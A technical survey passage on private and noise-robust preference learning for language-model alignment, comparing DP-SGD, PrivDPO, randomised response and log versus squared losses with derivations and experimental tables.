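*Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is an early application of DP-SGD to alignment. Results for DPO have been poor so far. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=16$, which is very weak protection. The model ranked 55% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO, and its average margin was 0.01 instead of 0.39. Varying the clipping limit between 0.1 and 100 made no clear difference.

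The number of parameters probably explains much of this. With three billion parameters, a batch of 64 and noise of standard deviation $C$ in every direction, the averaged noise is about 860 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. Most of this noise points in directions irrelevant to preferences, but it still disturbs the model. For a linear layer with 2,000 weights, the ratio is 0.7.

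DP-SGD is also awkward to run because it clips each record's gradient separately, while standard software for large models spreads gradients over several processors and never assembles the gradient for a single record. Jiang and colleagues therefore had to fit the whole model and its training state on every processor. Training the 3-billion-parameter model took six times as long as ordinary DPO and used more than 80 GB of memory per processor, and larger models did not fit.

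Cho and Sun's linear layer does better. They trained it on 32,000 HH-RLHF pairs with features from Gemma-2B-IT, protecting whole records with $\delta=10^{-5}$. It ranked 58.9% of held-out pairs correctly at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 59.7% at $\varepsilon=2$. Private DPO scored about 52% at every privacy budget. A pipeline that used half the data for a private reward model and half for a private policy update scored about 53%.

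The comparison is biased toward the reward model because Cho and Sun infer a trained policy's ranking of each pair from the total log-probabilities it gives the two responses. DPO's score divides each probability by the reference model's, which removes most of the bias toward short or common wording that the policy had before training. Without that step, a policy could learn the preferences and still rank many pairs wrongly. The private reward model's accuracy hardly rises as $\varepsilon$ quadruples, which Cho and Sun attribute to the frozen features.

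Their simulations with known rewards are a fairer test, and the result depends on $\beta$. With 1,000 comparisons, $\varepsilon=1$ and a strong penalty ($\beta=2$), the gap was 0.024 for the private reward model and 0.270 for private DPO, which did much worse than leaving the reference policy unchanged. Noise in a policy's parameters moves it away from the reference, and a high $\beta$ penalizes that movement heavily. At $\beta=1$, both methods had a gap of about 0.043. At $\beta=0.5$, the reward model was slightly better with 1,000 comparisons, but private DPO was clearly better with only 100.

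A private reward model can also improve answers without further private training. Cho and Sun draw several responses from the unmodified Gemma model and return the one the reward model scores highest. In one example, a user asked for a company founder's phone number. The method returned an invented number when choosing from two or four responses, and a refusal when choosing from eight or more.

When only the labels are private, accuracy is much closer to normal. Jiang and colleagues' method, PrivDPO, rests on the fact that flipping a label leaves the direction of the DPO gradient's axis unchanged and shifts its coefficient by exactly 1. If $\psi=1-\sigma(m)$ is the usual coefficient, PrivDPO replaces it with

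$$\psi+\frac{1}{e^\varepsilon-1}\quad\text{or}\quad\psi-1-\frac{1}{e^\varepsilon-1},$$

choosing the first with probability $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+1)$. The average is still $\psi$, and the method needs no separate gradients.

PrivDPO is closely related to randomised response, although Jiang and colleagues contrast the two. Since $\eta/(1-2\eta)=1/(e^\varepsilon-1)$ for randomised labels, these two coefficients are the ones that the debiased log loss gives to an unflipped and a flipped label. PrivDPO is therefore robust DPO applied to randomised labels. The randomisation could happen on each person's device with the same result, so the trainer's access to the raw labels brings no benefit. It can even be a disadvantage, because PrivDPO draws new randomness each time it uses a record. Two passes through the data therefore give a total privacy loss of $2\varepsilon$, while a label randomised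 once can be reused with no further loss.

The next table gives the results on HH-RLHF. The randomised-response row uses the uncorrected log loss, so the difference between it and PrivDPO measures the effect of debiasing.

| Method | Model | Protected | $\varepsilon$ | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with DP-SGD | Qwen2.5-3B | Whole record | 16 | 55% |
| DPO with DP-SGD | Gemma-2B | Whole record | 0.5 to 2 | 52% |
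| Linear reward model with DP-SGD | Gemma-2B | Whole record | 0.5 to 2 | 58.9% to 59.7% |
| Randomised response, uncorrected DPO | Qwen2.5-3B | Label | 0.5 / 1 | 58.6% / 60.3% |
| PrivDPO | Qwen2.5-3B | Label | 0.5 / 1 | 59.4% / 63.6% |
| Ordinary DPO | Qwen2.5-3B | Nothing | None | 64.8% |

On Llama and Pythia models of similar size, PrivDPO's accuracy was 1.0 to 2.3 points higher than that of uncorrected randomised response. Jiang and colleagues mostly used one random seed and put the variation between seeds at around one point, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. Accuracy is a better test than the average margin, which they treat as the most important measure, because uncorrected flips shrink margins even when they leave the ranking intact. PrivDPO's lead is much larger on the average margin. All the methods in the table use the logistic loss, so these results don't test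 the Brier score's calculated advantage under DP-SGD.

A label can also leak before preference training starts. Developers often first fine-tune the model on the preferred responses alone, which exposes the model to information about which response won. Jiang and colleagues fine-tune on both responses with equal weight, so this stage uses no labels and cannot leak them.

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* doesn't need to train the language model privately, because its synthetic comparisons are already private. The three passes that ordinary DPO makes through them in the experiments therefore don't weaken the privacy guarantee, and neither would switching to any other loss.

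## What each loss makes easy to compute and to prove

Output and objective perturbation both require a convex loss, and convexity also helps training without privacy. If a loss is convex in a model's parameters, every local minimum is also a global one, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a suboptimal one. In a linear reward model, the margin is $m=\theta^\top z$, where $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features, so any loss convex in $m$ is also convex in $\theta$.

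### Convexity and closed forms

The logistic loss is convex because its curvature, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, is never negative. For squared loss on the probability, the slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma'=\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so differentiating twice gives

$$\frac{d}{dm}(1-\sigma)^2=-2\sigma(1-\sigma)^2,$$

$$\frac{d^2}{dm^2}(1-\sigma)^2=-2\big[(1-\sigma)^2-2\sigma(1-\sigma)\big]\,\sigma(1-\sigma)=2\sigma(1-\sigma)^2(3\sigma-1).$$

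Only the last factor can be negative. The loss is not convex when the model gives the recorded label a probability below 1/3, that is, when the margin is below $-\ln 2\approx-0.69$.

For a linear model, the average squared error in the predicted probability can have more than one minimum. Suppose the only feature is length, in hundreds of words. In 90% of pairs, one response is 100 words longer and 80% of people prefer the longer one. In the other 10%, one response is 1,000 words longer and only 10% of people prefer the longer one. No single weight on length fits both groups. The error has a minimum of 0.096 at a weight of $-0.04$ and a lower minimum of 0.081 at a weight of 1.39. Between them it rises to 0.119, so gradient descent from a weight of zero ends at the worse minimum.

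At the better minimum, the model fits the large group exactly and ignores the small one. The logistic loss has a single minimum on the same data, at a weight of $-0.05$, where the model predicts that 49% of people prefer the slightly longer response instead of 80%. So the Brier score's extra minimum comes from its boundedness, which also makes it tolerant of outliers. With a bounded loss, a fit that ignores a minority of records can be good, but gradient descent may not find it.

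For linear rewards, minimising squared loss on the margin only requires solving $d$ linear equations in $d$ unknowns, as in the method of noisy sums. With 100,000 records and 2,000 features, this takes about $4\times10^{11}$ multiplications, which a modern computer can do in seconds. The logistic loss takes modestly more computation. Newton's method minimises it by solving a reweighted version of the same equations at each step, usually for about ten steps. Starting from zero, the first step gives exactly the least-squares solution with target $t=2$. The remaining steps correct for the curve of the sigmoid, which squared loss on the margin leaves out.

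### How far this matters for neural networks

In a neural network the margin is a non-convex function of the weights, so none of the three losses gives a convex problem. χPO makes the problem non-convex even for a log-linear policy, with any of these losses, because its margin contains the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as well as the ratio's logarithm.

With networks, the Brier score still has a weak gradient where the model confidently contradicts a label. DPO starts well away from that region. At $\beta=0.1$, a pair reaches the non-convex part of the loss only after the policy has shifted the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 1,000 against the recorded label.

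Minimising any of these losses is also far easier than directly maximising total reward, which is what a developer ultimately cares about. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) notes that picking the policy with the highest total reward on a dataset is NP-hard even for fairly simple classes of policy. Fitting a regression and then choosing the option with the highest prediction avoids that search.

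### Why squared loss is easier to analyse

Proofs for squared loss start from an exact identity. Code the labels as $+1$ and $-1$, let $h^*$ be the mean label on a pair, and let $h$ be a model's prediction of it. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[(h-y)^2\big]-\mathbb E\big[(h^*-y)^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(h-h^*)^2\big].$$

The excess loss is exactly the squared prediction error. This identity requires only that the average of $y$ is $h^*$. A randomised label multiplied by $c(\varepsilon)$ has the same average, so it can replace the clean label without changing the excess loss.

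The standard least-squares bound then needs one more step. On a single record, the loss of a wrong model minus that of the correct one is

$$(h-y)^2-(h^*-y)^2=(h-h^*)(h+h^*-2y).$$

With rescaled labels, the factor on the right is at most $2+2c(\varepsilon)$ in absolute value, so the variance of this difference is at most of order $c(\varepsilon)^2$ times the squared prediction error. A nearly correct model therefore has a small excess loss, but the variance of its excess loss is also small. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance to bound the probability that a sample average is far from its expected value, then gives a squared error of order $c(\varepsilon)^2\log|\mathcal H|/n$. Without the link between error and variance, the bound would fall only as $1/\sqrt n$.

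With log loss, the difference in loss on one record is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which can be arbitrarily large. The Hellinger proof for the noise-aware loss avoids this by averaging the square root of the likelihood ratio, and this average stays finite however large the losses are. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) shows that the same argument works for outcomes between 0 and 1, such as a soft label of 0.75. It does not work for rescaled labels like 1.33, because no probability distribution on 0 and 1 has that average. A proof for log loss therefore needs either noise in the prediction, as in the noise-aware loss, or a different argument.

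### When the class does not contain the true model

Weng and colleagues assume in both of their lemmas that one of the candidate models is correct. The losses behave differently when none is correct.

With unlimited data, minimizing squared loss selects the model in the class whose predictions have the smallest mean squared error. If the class contains a nearly correct model, the selected model will therefore be nearly correct too. The bound for Huber corruption depends on this property.

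Minimizing log loss selects the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, but that candidate can have a much larger squared error than another. Suppose people are evenly split on every pair. Model A predicts 50% on 99% of the pairs and has a margin of 20 on the rest, where it predicts nearly 100%. Model B predicts 30% on all of them. The excess log loss is 0.093 for A and 0.087 for B, so minimizing log loss selects B, even though the mean squared error is 0.0025 for A and 0.04 for B. Limiting the margins to 4 would reduce A's excess log loss to 0.013, so A would be selected instead.

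The Hellinger proof also assumes that the labels come from the model in the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which keeps the average square root of that ratio below 1. Otherwise the average can exceed 1, and the proof gives no bound.

Wang and colleagues point out that maximum likelihood in general requires a class that contains the full distribution of outcomes, while squared loss requires only the correct average. For a choice between two responses, maximum likelihood requires nothing more than squared loss does, because the average determines the distribution.

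### The cost of inverting the sigmoid

Either proof ends with a bound on the error in probabilities, while the suboptimality gap depends on rewards. An error in the margin is roughly the error in the probability divided by the slope of the sigmoid,

$$\sigma'(m)=\frac{1}{2+e^{m}+e^{-m}}.$$

If rewards lie in $[0,R]$, true margins can reach $R$. Square χPO and Priv-χPO let fitted margins reach $2R$, and Weng and colleagues list a factor of $e^{2R}$ for both.

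| Largest reward $R$ | $1/\sigma'(R)$ | $1/\sigma'(2R)$ | $e^{2R}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 22 | 405 | 403 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,028 | 22,026 |

At a true margin of 5, a model that predicts 98.3% instead of 99.3% is off by only one percentage point, but its margin is 4.1. Since the statistical error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, the number of records needed grows with the square of the factor multiplying that error. Going from $R=1$ to $R=3$ multiplies the number of records needed by $e^8$, or about 3,000.

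These are worst-case figures, and log loss can do better than this on clean labels. For small errors, the excess log loss is about $(q-p)^2/(2p(1-p))$, or $p(1-p)(\Delta m)^2/2$ in terms of the margin error $\Delta m$. A bound on the excess loss therefore bounds the margin error in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 12 at a margin of 5 instead of 150. This likelihood argument uses the fact that labels on lopsided pairs hardly vary.

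Several recent bounds have this square root. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an extra factor of $\sqrt\kappa$ for learning from preferences instead of rewards, where $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope and differs from the $\kappa$ of Square χPO. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) bounds the sum of squared margin errors by a logarithm times $2e$. The $e$ is presumably $e^R$ with the reward range $R$ set to 1, which makes the exponential dependence on $R$ look like a constant.

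Randomised labels remove the advantage. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, each item in a pair is preferred in at least 38% of the reports, so the labels vary a lot even when people almost all agree.

### Attempts to avoid the exponential factor

Choosing better comparisons helps more than changing the loss. For example, if the reference model's response has a reward of 0, the current policy's response has 5, and a better response has 6, then the current policy's response beats the reference 99.3% of the time and the better response beats it 99.8% of the time. Telling those rates apart by two standard errors takes about 2,000 labels for each. If the two good responses are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 labels are enough to distinguish that rate from an even split. With randomised labels at $\varepsilon=0.5$, the first method needs about 1.8 million labels for each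 rate, and the direct comparison needs about 310 in total.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, build an online method, SE-POPO, on this observation. They criticise methods that take the second response from the reference model, as PrivXPO does, because a weak opponent loses almost every comparison, so the comparisons provide little information. SE-POPO divides training into intervals. In each one, a fixed policy acts as the opponent and supplies the second response, while the learner trains with DPO's log loss plus a bonus for policies that it predicts will beat this opponent. The policy learned in one interval becomes the opponent in the next.

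The proof uses a lemma about close opponents. Let $y^*$ be the best response, and let $y$ be a response whose reward is at most 1 above the opponent's. Then the reward that $y$ loses relative to $y^*$ is at most $20R$ times the difference between the win rates of $y^*$ and $y$ against the opponent. This replaces the exponential factor with a linear one, so the number of labels grows polynomially with $R$. The 2024 paper on XPO, from which PrivXPO derives, had left open whether any method could achieve this. But SE-POPO requires people to label new responses during training, so a developer who has only a fixed dataset cannot use it.

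*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) replaces a related factor, exponential in $r_{\max}/\beta$, with polynomial factors. Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponential factor is about 22,000. Without it, however, the method's total loss of reward over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ instead of $\sqrt T$. For $\beta=1$ the exponent is 2/3. The paper conjectures that any method without the exponential factor must have a similar rate, worse than $\sqrt T$.

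According to *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, one 2022 analysis avoided $\kappa$ by assuming a linear preference model instead of a sigmoid. In a linear model, the probability is a straight-line function of the margin, for example $\frac12+\frac m2$. Squared loss on the margin with $t=1$ fits this model exactly. The assumption fails for strong preferences. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the two margins are 0.8 each, and the model predicts that 130% of people prefer A to C.

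### The case for log loss

When the Bradley-Terry model is correct, minimising log loss is maximum likelihood, and in large samples no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance. Minimising the Brier score is less efficient because it gives less weight to pairs with large margins. Suppose the margin is a single parameter times a feature, and half the pairs have a true margin of 1 and half a margin of 2. Minimising the Brier score then takes about 10% more records than minimising log loss to reach the same accuracy. If the margins are 1 and 4, it takes 93% more.

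A larger advantage appears when the best decision almost never goes wrong. Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits*, study a learner that predicts the cost of each action, between 0 and 1, and then takes the action with the lowest prediction. Let $L^*$ be the average cost of the best policy, $A$ the number of actions and $|\mathcal F|$ the number of candidate models. With log loss, and leaving out smaller logarithmic terms, the learned policy's extra cost is at most of order

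$$\sqrt{\frac{L^*A\log|\mathcal F|}{n}}+\frac{A\log|\mathcal F|}{n}.$$

When $L^*$ is around $1/n$, the bound falls as $1/n$. They prove that least squares can be stuck at $1/\sqrt n$ on such problems.

Wang and colleagues give a simplified counterexample, described here for a dataset of 10,000 records. It has two situations, one common and one that appears about once in the dataset. In the common situation, action 1 costs 1 with probability 0.00125% and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always costs 0.00125. In the rare situation, action 1 costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and action 2 costs 0.5. The learner has two candidate models. One is correct, and the other predicts that action 1 costs 0.0025 in the common situation and 0 in the rare one.

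There is about an 18% chance that the rare situation appears exactly once and that action 1 costs nothing in that record. Suppose action 1 also costs nothing in every common record. The correct model's total squared error is then 0.25, almost all of it from the rare record, and the wrong model's is 0.06. Least squares therefore selects the wrong model, which takes action 2 in the common situation and incurs 100 times the necessary cost. Log loss selects the correct model, whose total log loss is 0.8, compared with 25 for the wrong one. An error of 0.0025 adds a negligible amount to squared loss wherever it occurs, whereas log loss penalises it heavily when the true cost is near zero.

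Foster and Krishnamurthy's proof measures errors by the triangular discrimination, $(p-q)^2/(p+q)$, which is the squared error divided by the sum of the two values. It is at most twice the KL divergence, so a model with low excess log loss also has a low triangular discrimination.

Ayoub and colleagues explain the same gap through the average absolute error, which bounds the loss from bad decisions more tightly than the root-mean-square error does. If a model is wrong by 50 percentage points on 1% of pairs and correct on the rest, the average absolute error is 0.5 points and the root-mean-square error is 5. They note that minimising the absolute error directly doesn't work, because it fits the median outcome instead of the mean. With binary labels, the median is the majority's choice. The absolute error on the probability of the recorded label is $1-\sigma(m)$, the sigmoid loss, which explains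 why that loss recovers rankings but not preference strengths.

None of these theorems concerns comparisons between responses, and two things limit how far they carry over. The fast rates apply to observed costs, so for preferences they would apply most naturally to win rates, and converting win rates into rewards reintroduces a dependence on the slope of the sigmoid. The fast rates also require nearly certain outcomes, so a learner using noisy labels loses the benefit. With labels flipped at a rate of 10%, for example, every possible recorded outcome has a probability of at least 10%.

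The experiments support log loss but do not isolate its effect. Foster and Krishnamurthy tested their methods on classification tasks from a collection of more than 500 datasets. When they switched an existing algorithm from squared loss to log loss, the new version beat the old one on 55 more datasets than it lost, while their new way of choosing actions added little. But the switch also replaced a linear model with one that applies a sigmoid, so in the terms used for preferences, they compared the logistic loss with squared loss on the margin rather than with the Brier score. Ayoub and colleagues also found an advantage for log loss with linear models, but only in one environment, a simulated inverted pendulum.

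### Preferences that go in circles

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first because A has the most wins, even though most people prefer C to A.

The usual goal in such cases is the minimax winner, the policy with the best win rate against its most difficult opponent. In the example, it answers A 14% of the time, B 29% and C 57%, and no opponent can beat it more than half the time. The duality gap measures how far a policy $\hat\pi$ is from this. Write $\ell^*=2P-1$ for the preference probability rescaled to lie between $-1$ and 1. The gap is

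$$\max_\pi \ell^*(\pi,\hat\pi)-\min_\pi \ell^*(\hat\pi,\pi),$$

which is 0 for the minimax winner and 0.8 for a policy that always answers A.

Squared loss carries over to this setting because its identity does not mention rewards or sigmoids. In iterative Square χPO, Zhou and colleagues fit a function $\ell(x,a^1,a^0)$ to the rescaled labels by least squares:

$$\hat\ell=\arg\min_{\ell\in\mathcal L}\sum_i\big(\ell(x_i,a_i^1,a_i^0)-c(\varepsilon)s_i\big)^2.$$

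Here $s_i=\pm1$ is the randomised label and $\mathcal L$ is the class of candidate functions. Setting $\ell=2\sigma(m)-1$ recovers the ordinary Square χPO loss. Log loss could fit the same probabilities, but squared loss lets Zhou and colleagues use one lemma for both kinds of preference, with or without privacy and corruption.

The policy then improves by self-play on prompts that need no labels. In each round, the current policy supplies an opponent's response, and $\hat\ell$ scores other responses by how often it predicts they would beat the opponent's. An update moves the policy towards higher scores, with penalties for moving away from the reference model and the current policy. The update minimises a squared loss on a margin, which fits changes in log-ratios, with χPO's added ratio term, to differences in score. Self-play uses the labels only through $\hat\ell$, so further rounds do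 not weaken the privacy guarantee.

For corruption before randomisation, the duality gap is at most of order

$$\min_{C\ge1}\left\{\text{subopt}(\hat\pi,C)+C\left(\frac{VH}{\sqrt k}+c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{H+\log|\mathcal L|}{n}}+\sqrt{\alpha H}\right)\right\},$$

where $H=\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$, $k$ is the number of unlabelled samples, $V$ limits the implicit reward differences, and $C$ limits how far the opponents may be from the reference model. The term $\text{subopt}(\hat\pi,C)$ is the additional advantage that opponents beyond that limit could gain.

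The factor $e^{2R}$ is absent because the goal is a win rate, so the proof does not have to invert the sigmoid. Such a factor can remain even under a general preference model. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) also allows cyclic preferences, but it passes a score for each pair through the logistic function, and its bounds still contain the inverse of that function's slope or the square root of that inverse.

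Dropping the assumption that preferences come from a reward makes the coverage requirement stricter. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that, for general preferences, covering a single good policy is not enough, because the data must also show how that policy fares against its strongest opponents.

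## Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Experiments can test two predictions from the theory. When the flip rate is known, the debiased log loss, the noise-aware log loss and the rescaled squared loss should do about equally well, because the same privacy factor applies to all three. Under Huber corruption, squared loss on the probability has a guarantee that nobody has yet proved for log loss. To test either prediction, an experimenter has to start from trustworthy labels, corrupt a known share of them, and change only the loss between runs.

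### Square χPO against χPO

Zhou and colleagues supplemented their theory with a small test of Square χPO. GPT-4o wrote 1,697 records, each with a financial situation, a cautious response and a risky one. In one record, the user has $10,000 to start a clothing line. The cautious response is to sell affordable designs online, and the risky one is to open a luxury shop before there is any demand. The cautious response always counts as preferred.

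They first fine-tuned GPT2-large, a 2019 model with under a billion parameters, on the cautious responses. They then trained it further on 85% of the records, after damaging the labels with randomised response at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and corruption at $\alpha=0.1$. They tried applying the two kinds of damage in both orders. Llama 3 70B compared the resulting model's answers with those of the model that had only been fine-tuned, using the 10% of prompts held out for testing, about 170.

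| Order | χPO (log loss) | Square χPO |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption first | 64.2% | 67.0% |
| Randomisation first | 59.8% | 60.0% |

Zhou and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05 for these win rates over five seeds. These must be fractions (2 to 5 percentage points), since a single answer out of 170 moves a win rate by 0.6 points. On that reading, the 2.8-point lead of Square χPO with corruption first has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it could easily be chance. Square χPO has no lead with randomisation first.

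The comparison also changes both the loss and the correction for flipped labels. For χPO, Zhou and colleagues followed the original implementation and mention no correction for flips. They ran Square χPO as published, with every label multiplied by $c(0.5)=4.08$. With unlimited data and corruption applied first, the uncorrected log loss would give the cautious response a probability of 60%, and the rescaled squared loss would give it 90%. If the 2.8-point difference is real, the rescaling could account for all of it.

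The difference between the two orders is more solid, at 4.4 points for χPO and 7.0 for Square χPO, each nearly three standard errors. It has a simple explanation. In the code, each record carries a marker that starts at 0, and the label flips if the marker ends at 1. Randomised response switches the marker with probability 0.378, while corruption sets it to 1 with probability 0.1. The total flip rates are therefore

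$$0.1\times0.622+0.9\times0.378=40.2\%$$

with corruption first, and

$$0.1+0.9\times0.378=44.0\%$$

with randomisation first. These rates look similar, but a label's value is proportional to $(1-2\eta)^2$, so a label flipped at 40.2% is worth 2.6 times as much as one flipped at 44.0%. By that rule, the 1,442 training labels carry about as much information as 55 clean labels in one case and 21 in the other. Any method should do worse with randomisation first, whatever its loss.

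The same arithmetic shows that the corruption in this test only adds random flipping, since a corrupted label is always the wrong one and every record is equally likely to be corrupted. Huber's model also allows corruption that targets certain pairs or favours one style. A bounded loss should have an advantage against that kind of corruption, but the experiment does not include it.

The fine-tuning stage trained only on the cautious responses, which it identified from the unflipped labels. The baseline had therefore already learned to be cautious, and the final models lack the privacy guarantee that the randomisation was meant to provide.

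### Changing only the loss

Weng and colleagues reused this dataset, model and judge to compare the three corrected losses without corruption, keeping $\varepsilon=0.5$. All three win rates were between 63.8% and 65.8%, with standard deviations across five seeds between 1.2 and 5.6 points. Square χPO had reached 67.0% in the earlier test, with noisier labels, so repeating the experiment changes the result by at least as much as switching the loss.

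They then ran the comparison on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of answers with safety labels. They kept only the 10,813 pairs in which exactly one answer was safe, and drew 1,697 of those to match the size of the financial dataset. They treated the safe answer as the preferred one and used 170 prompts as the test set. They ran each loss five times with different random flips, so the judge made 850 comparisons per loss.

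| Loss | Win rate | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-aware log loss | 61.45% | 2.81 |
| Debiased log loss | 61.95% | 2.50 |
| Rescaled squared loss | 61.64% | 2.25 |

The largest gap is half a point, or about four comparisons out of 850. A win rate near 61% measured on 170 prompts has a standard error of 3.7 points. Averaging five runs reduces the error, but by less than five fresh sets of prompts would, because every run answers the same 170. Judging by the spread between seeds, the difference between two losses has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a true difference of 3 points could have gone unnoticed. Detecting a half-point gap at two standard errors would take about 76,000 independent comparisons per loss.

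The results agree with the theory, as Weng and colleagues conclude, but they would also agree with many other theories, partly because two of the three losses are almost the same function at this flip rate. As the predicted probability of the recorded label rises from 0 to 1, the slope of the rescaled squared loss with respect to that probability falls from 5.08 to 3.08, and the slope of the noise-aware log loss falls from 0.649 to 0.393. Both fall by a factor of exactly $e^{\varepsilon}$, or about 1.65, and if one loss is multiplied by a suitable constant, the two slopes never differ by more than about 6%. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, largely cancels such constants, so these two losses should give nearly the same model even in an experiment of unlimited size.

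At a margin of 3, the debiased log loss keeps 78% of the gradient it had at zero, while the squared loss keeps 14%. But Weng and colleagues set $\beta=0.01$, so a policy that has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of the other still has a margin below 0.03, where all three losses have equally strong gradients. Margins rise quickly only when a response has become hundreds of times as likely as under the reference model, because χPO's extra ratio term then dominates.

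Neither dataset has a run with clean labels or an uncorrected loss, so these results cannot show whether correcting for flips improves the model.

### Does correcting for flips help?

Chowdhury and colleagues tested this in their paper on robust DPO, which uses the debiased log loss. The task was to continue an IMDb film review so that it sounds positive. They used GPT2-large, fine-tuned on IMDb reviews, to generate four continuations of each opening, giving six pairs per opening, and took the true reward from a sentiment classifier. They discarded pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less, then trained on 10,000 of the rest with 40% of the labels flipped.

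After 1,000 steps, DPO trained on clean labels had a mean reward of 0.99, and DPO trained on the flipped labels had 0.88. Robust DPO, which was given the flip rate, scored 0.99 at every checkpoint. The next table adds the margin that minimizes each average loss for a pair with a clear winner and 40% of labels flipped. This calculation is not in the paper.

| Method | Best margin | Mean reward, 200 steps | Mean reward, 1,000 steps |
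|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | Infinite | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| IPO, $t=1/2$ | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The rewards follow the margins almost perfectly. If all the methods used the same $\beta$, the ranking may mostly reflect how far each loss lets the policy move from the reference model. Moving further helps on this task because the only goal is positive sentiment and the classifier's score cannot exceed 1. DPO on clean labels also has an infinite best margin here and also scored 0.99. Lowering $\beta$ for DPO and IPO might have closed much of the gap without any correction.

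IPO's low score is therefore weak evidence against squared loss on the margin. Chowdhury and colleagues compared a corrected log loss with an uncorrected IPO, whose margins had shrunk to a fifth of their proper size. Their method for correcting IPO multiplies the target by five at this flip rate, but they did not test it.

The results are also unstable. DPO scored 0.93 at 200 steps, 0.72 at 400 and 0.88 at 600. The paper's standard deviations (0.32 for DPO at the end) measure how much the generated reviews differ from each other, not how much the results would vary between training runs.

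Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the test with a separate reward model and PPO. The mean reward was 0.78 with the ordinary log loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with debiasing, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. Debiasing again did best of the three, but smoothing also beat the ordinary loss even though it shrinks margins, so margin size cannot fully explain the results in this pipeline.

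For dialogue, they used Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons and added no label flips. They tried assumed flip rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for robust DPO and kept 0.1, which ranked the most pairs correctly on part of the test set. Each score is the percentage improvement over the fine-tuned model in how often a judge preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's chosen answer.

| Method | GPT2-large | Llama-2-7B |
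|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| Conservative DPO, $\eta=0.1$ | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Robust DPO, $\eta=0.1$ | 24.3% | 51.2% |

Robust DPO had an advantage here because it got the best of four settings, chosen using test data, while the other methods got one setting each. The methods again rank in the order of their margins, which debiasing increases and smoothing reduces. The real flip rate in this dataset is unknown, so the result cannot confirm that debiasing removed the effect of wrong labels.

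### Symmetric losses on digits and dialogue

Nishimori and colleagues tested robust DPO and found no benefit. To test their own symmetric losses, they first added label flips to the handwritten-digit experiment described earlier. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which the model scored the larger digit higher.

| Added flips | Logistic | Hinge | Sigmoid | Ramp | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
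| None | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 77.7 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 76.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 74.0 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 70.0 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 61.6 |

At a flip rate of 20%, the sigmoid loss is 11.7 points ahead of the logistic loss. With unlimited data both losses would rank the digits correctly, so the gap must come from the limited number of pairs. Over 100 passes the model could memorise individual labels, and under the logistic loss a flipped label keeps a strong influence on training until the model fits it. Under the sigmoid and ramp losses, such a label has almost no influence once the model confidently predicts the opposite. The unhinged loss, which is unbounded, starts far behind the logistic loss, matches it at 20% and leads it by 3.8 points at 30%, so symmetry gives some protection even without a bound.

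If memorisation is the cause, the gap should be smaller for language models, which usually see each record once. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one pass over 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, and separately over 20,000 from UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. They used $\beta=0.1$ for all methods and gave robust DPO the true rate of added flips. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was more helpful than a reference answer. They tested ROPO, a 2024 method, using only its loss, which mixes the logistic and sigmoid losses.

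| Method | HH-RLHF, 0% | 20% | 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| Conservative DPO | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

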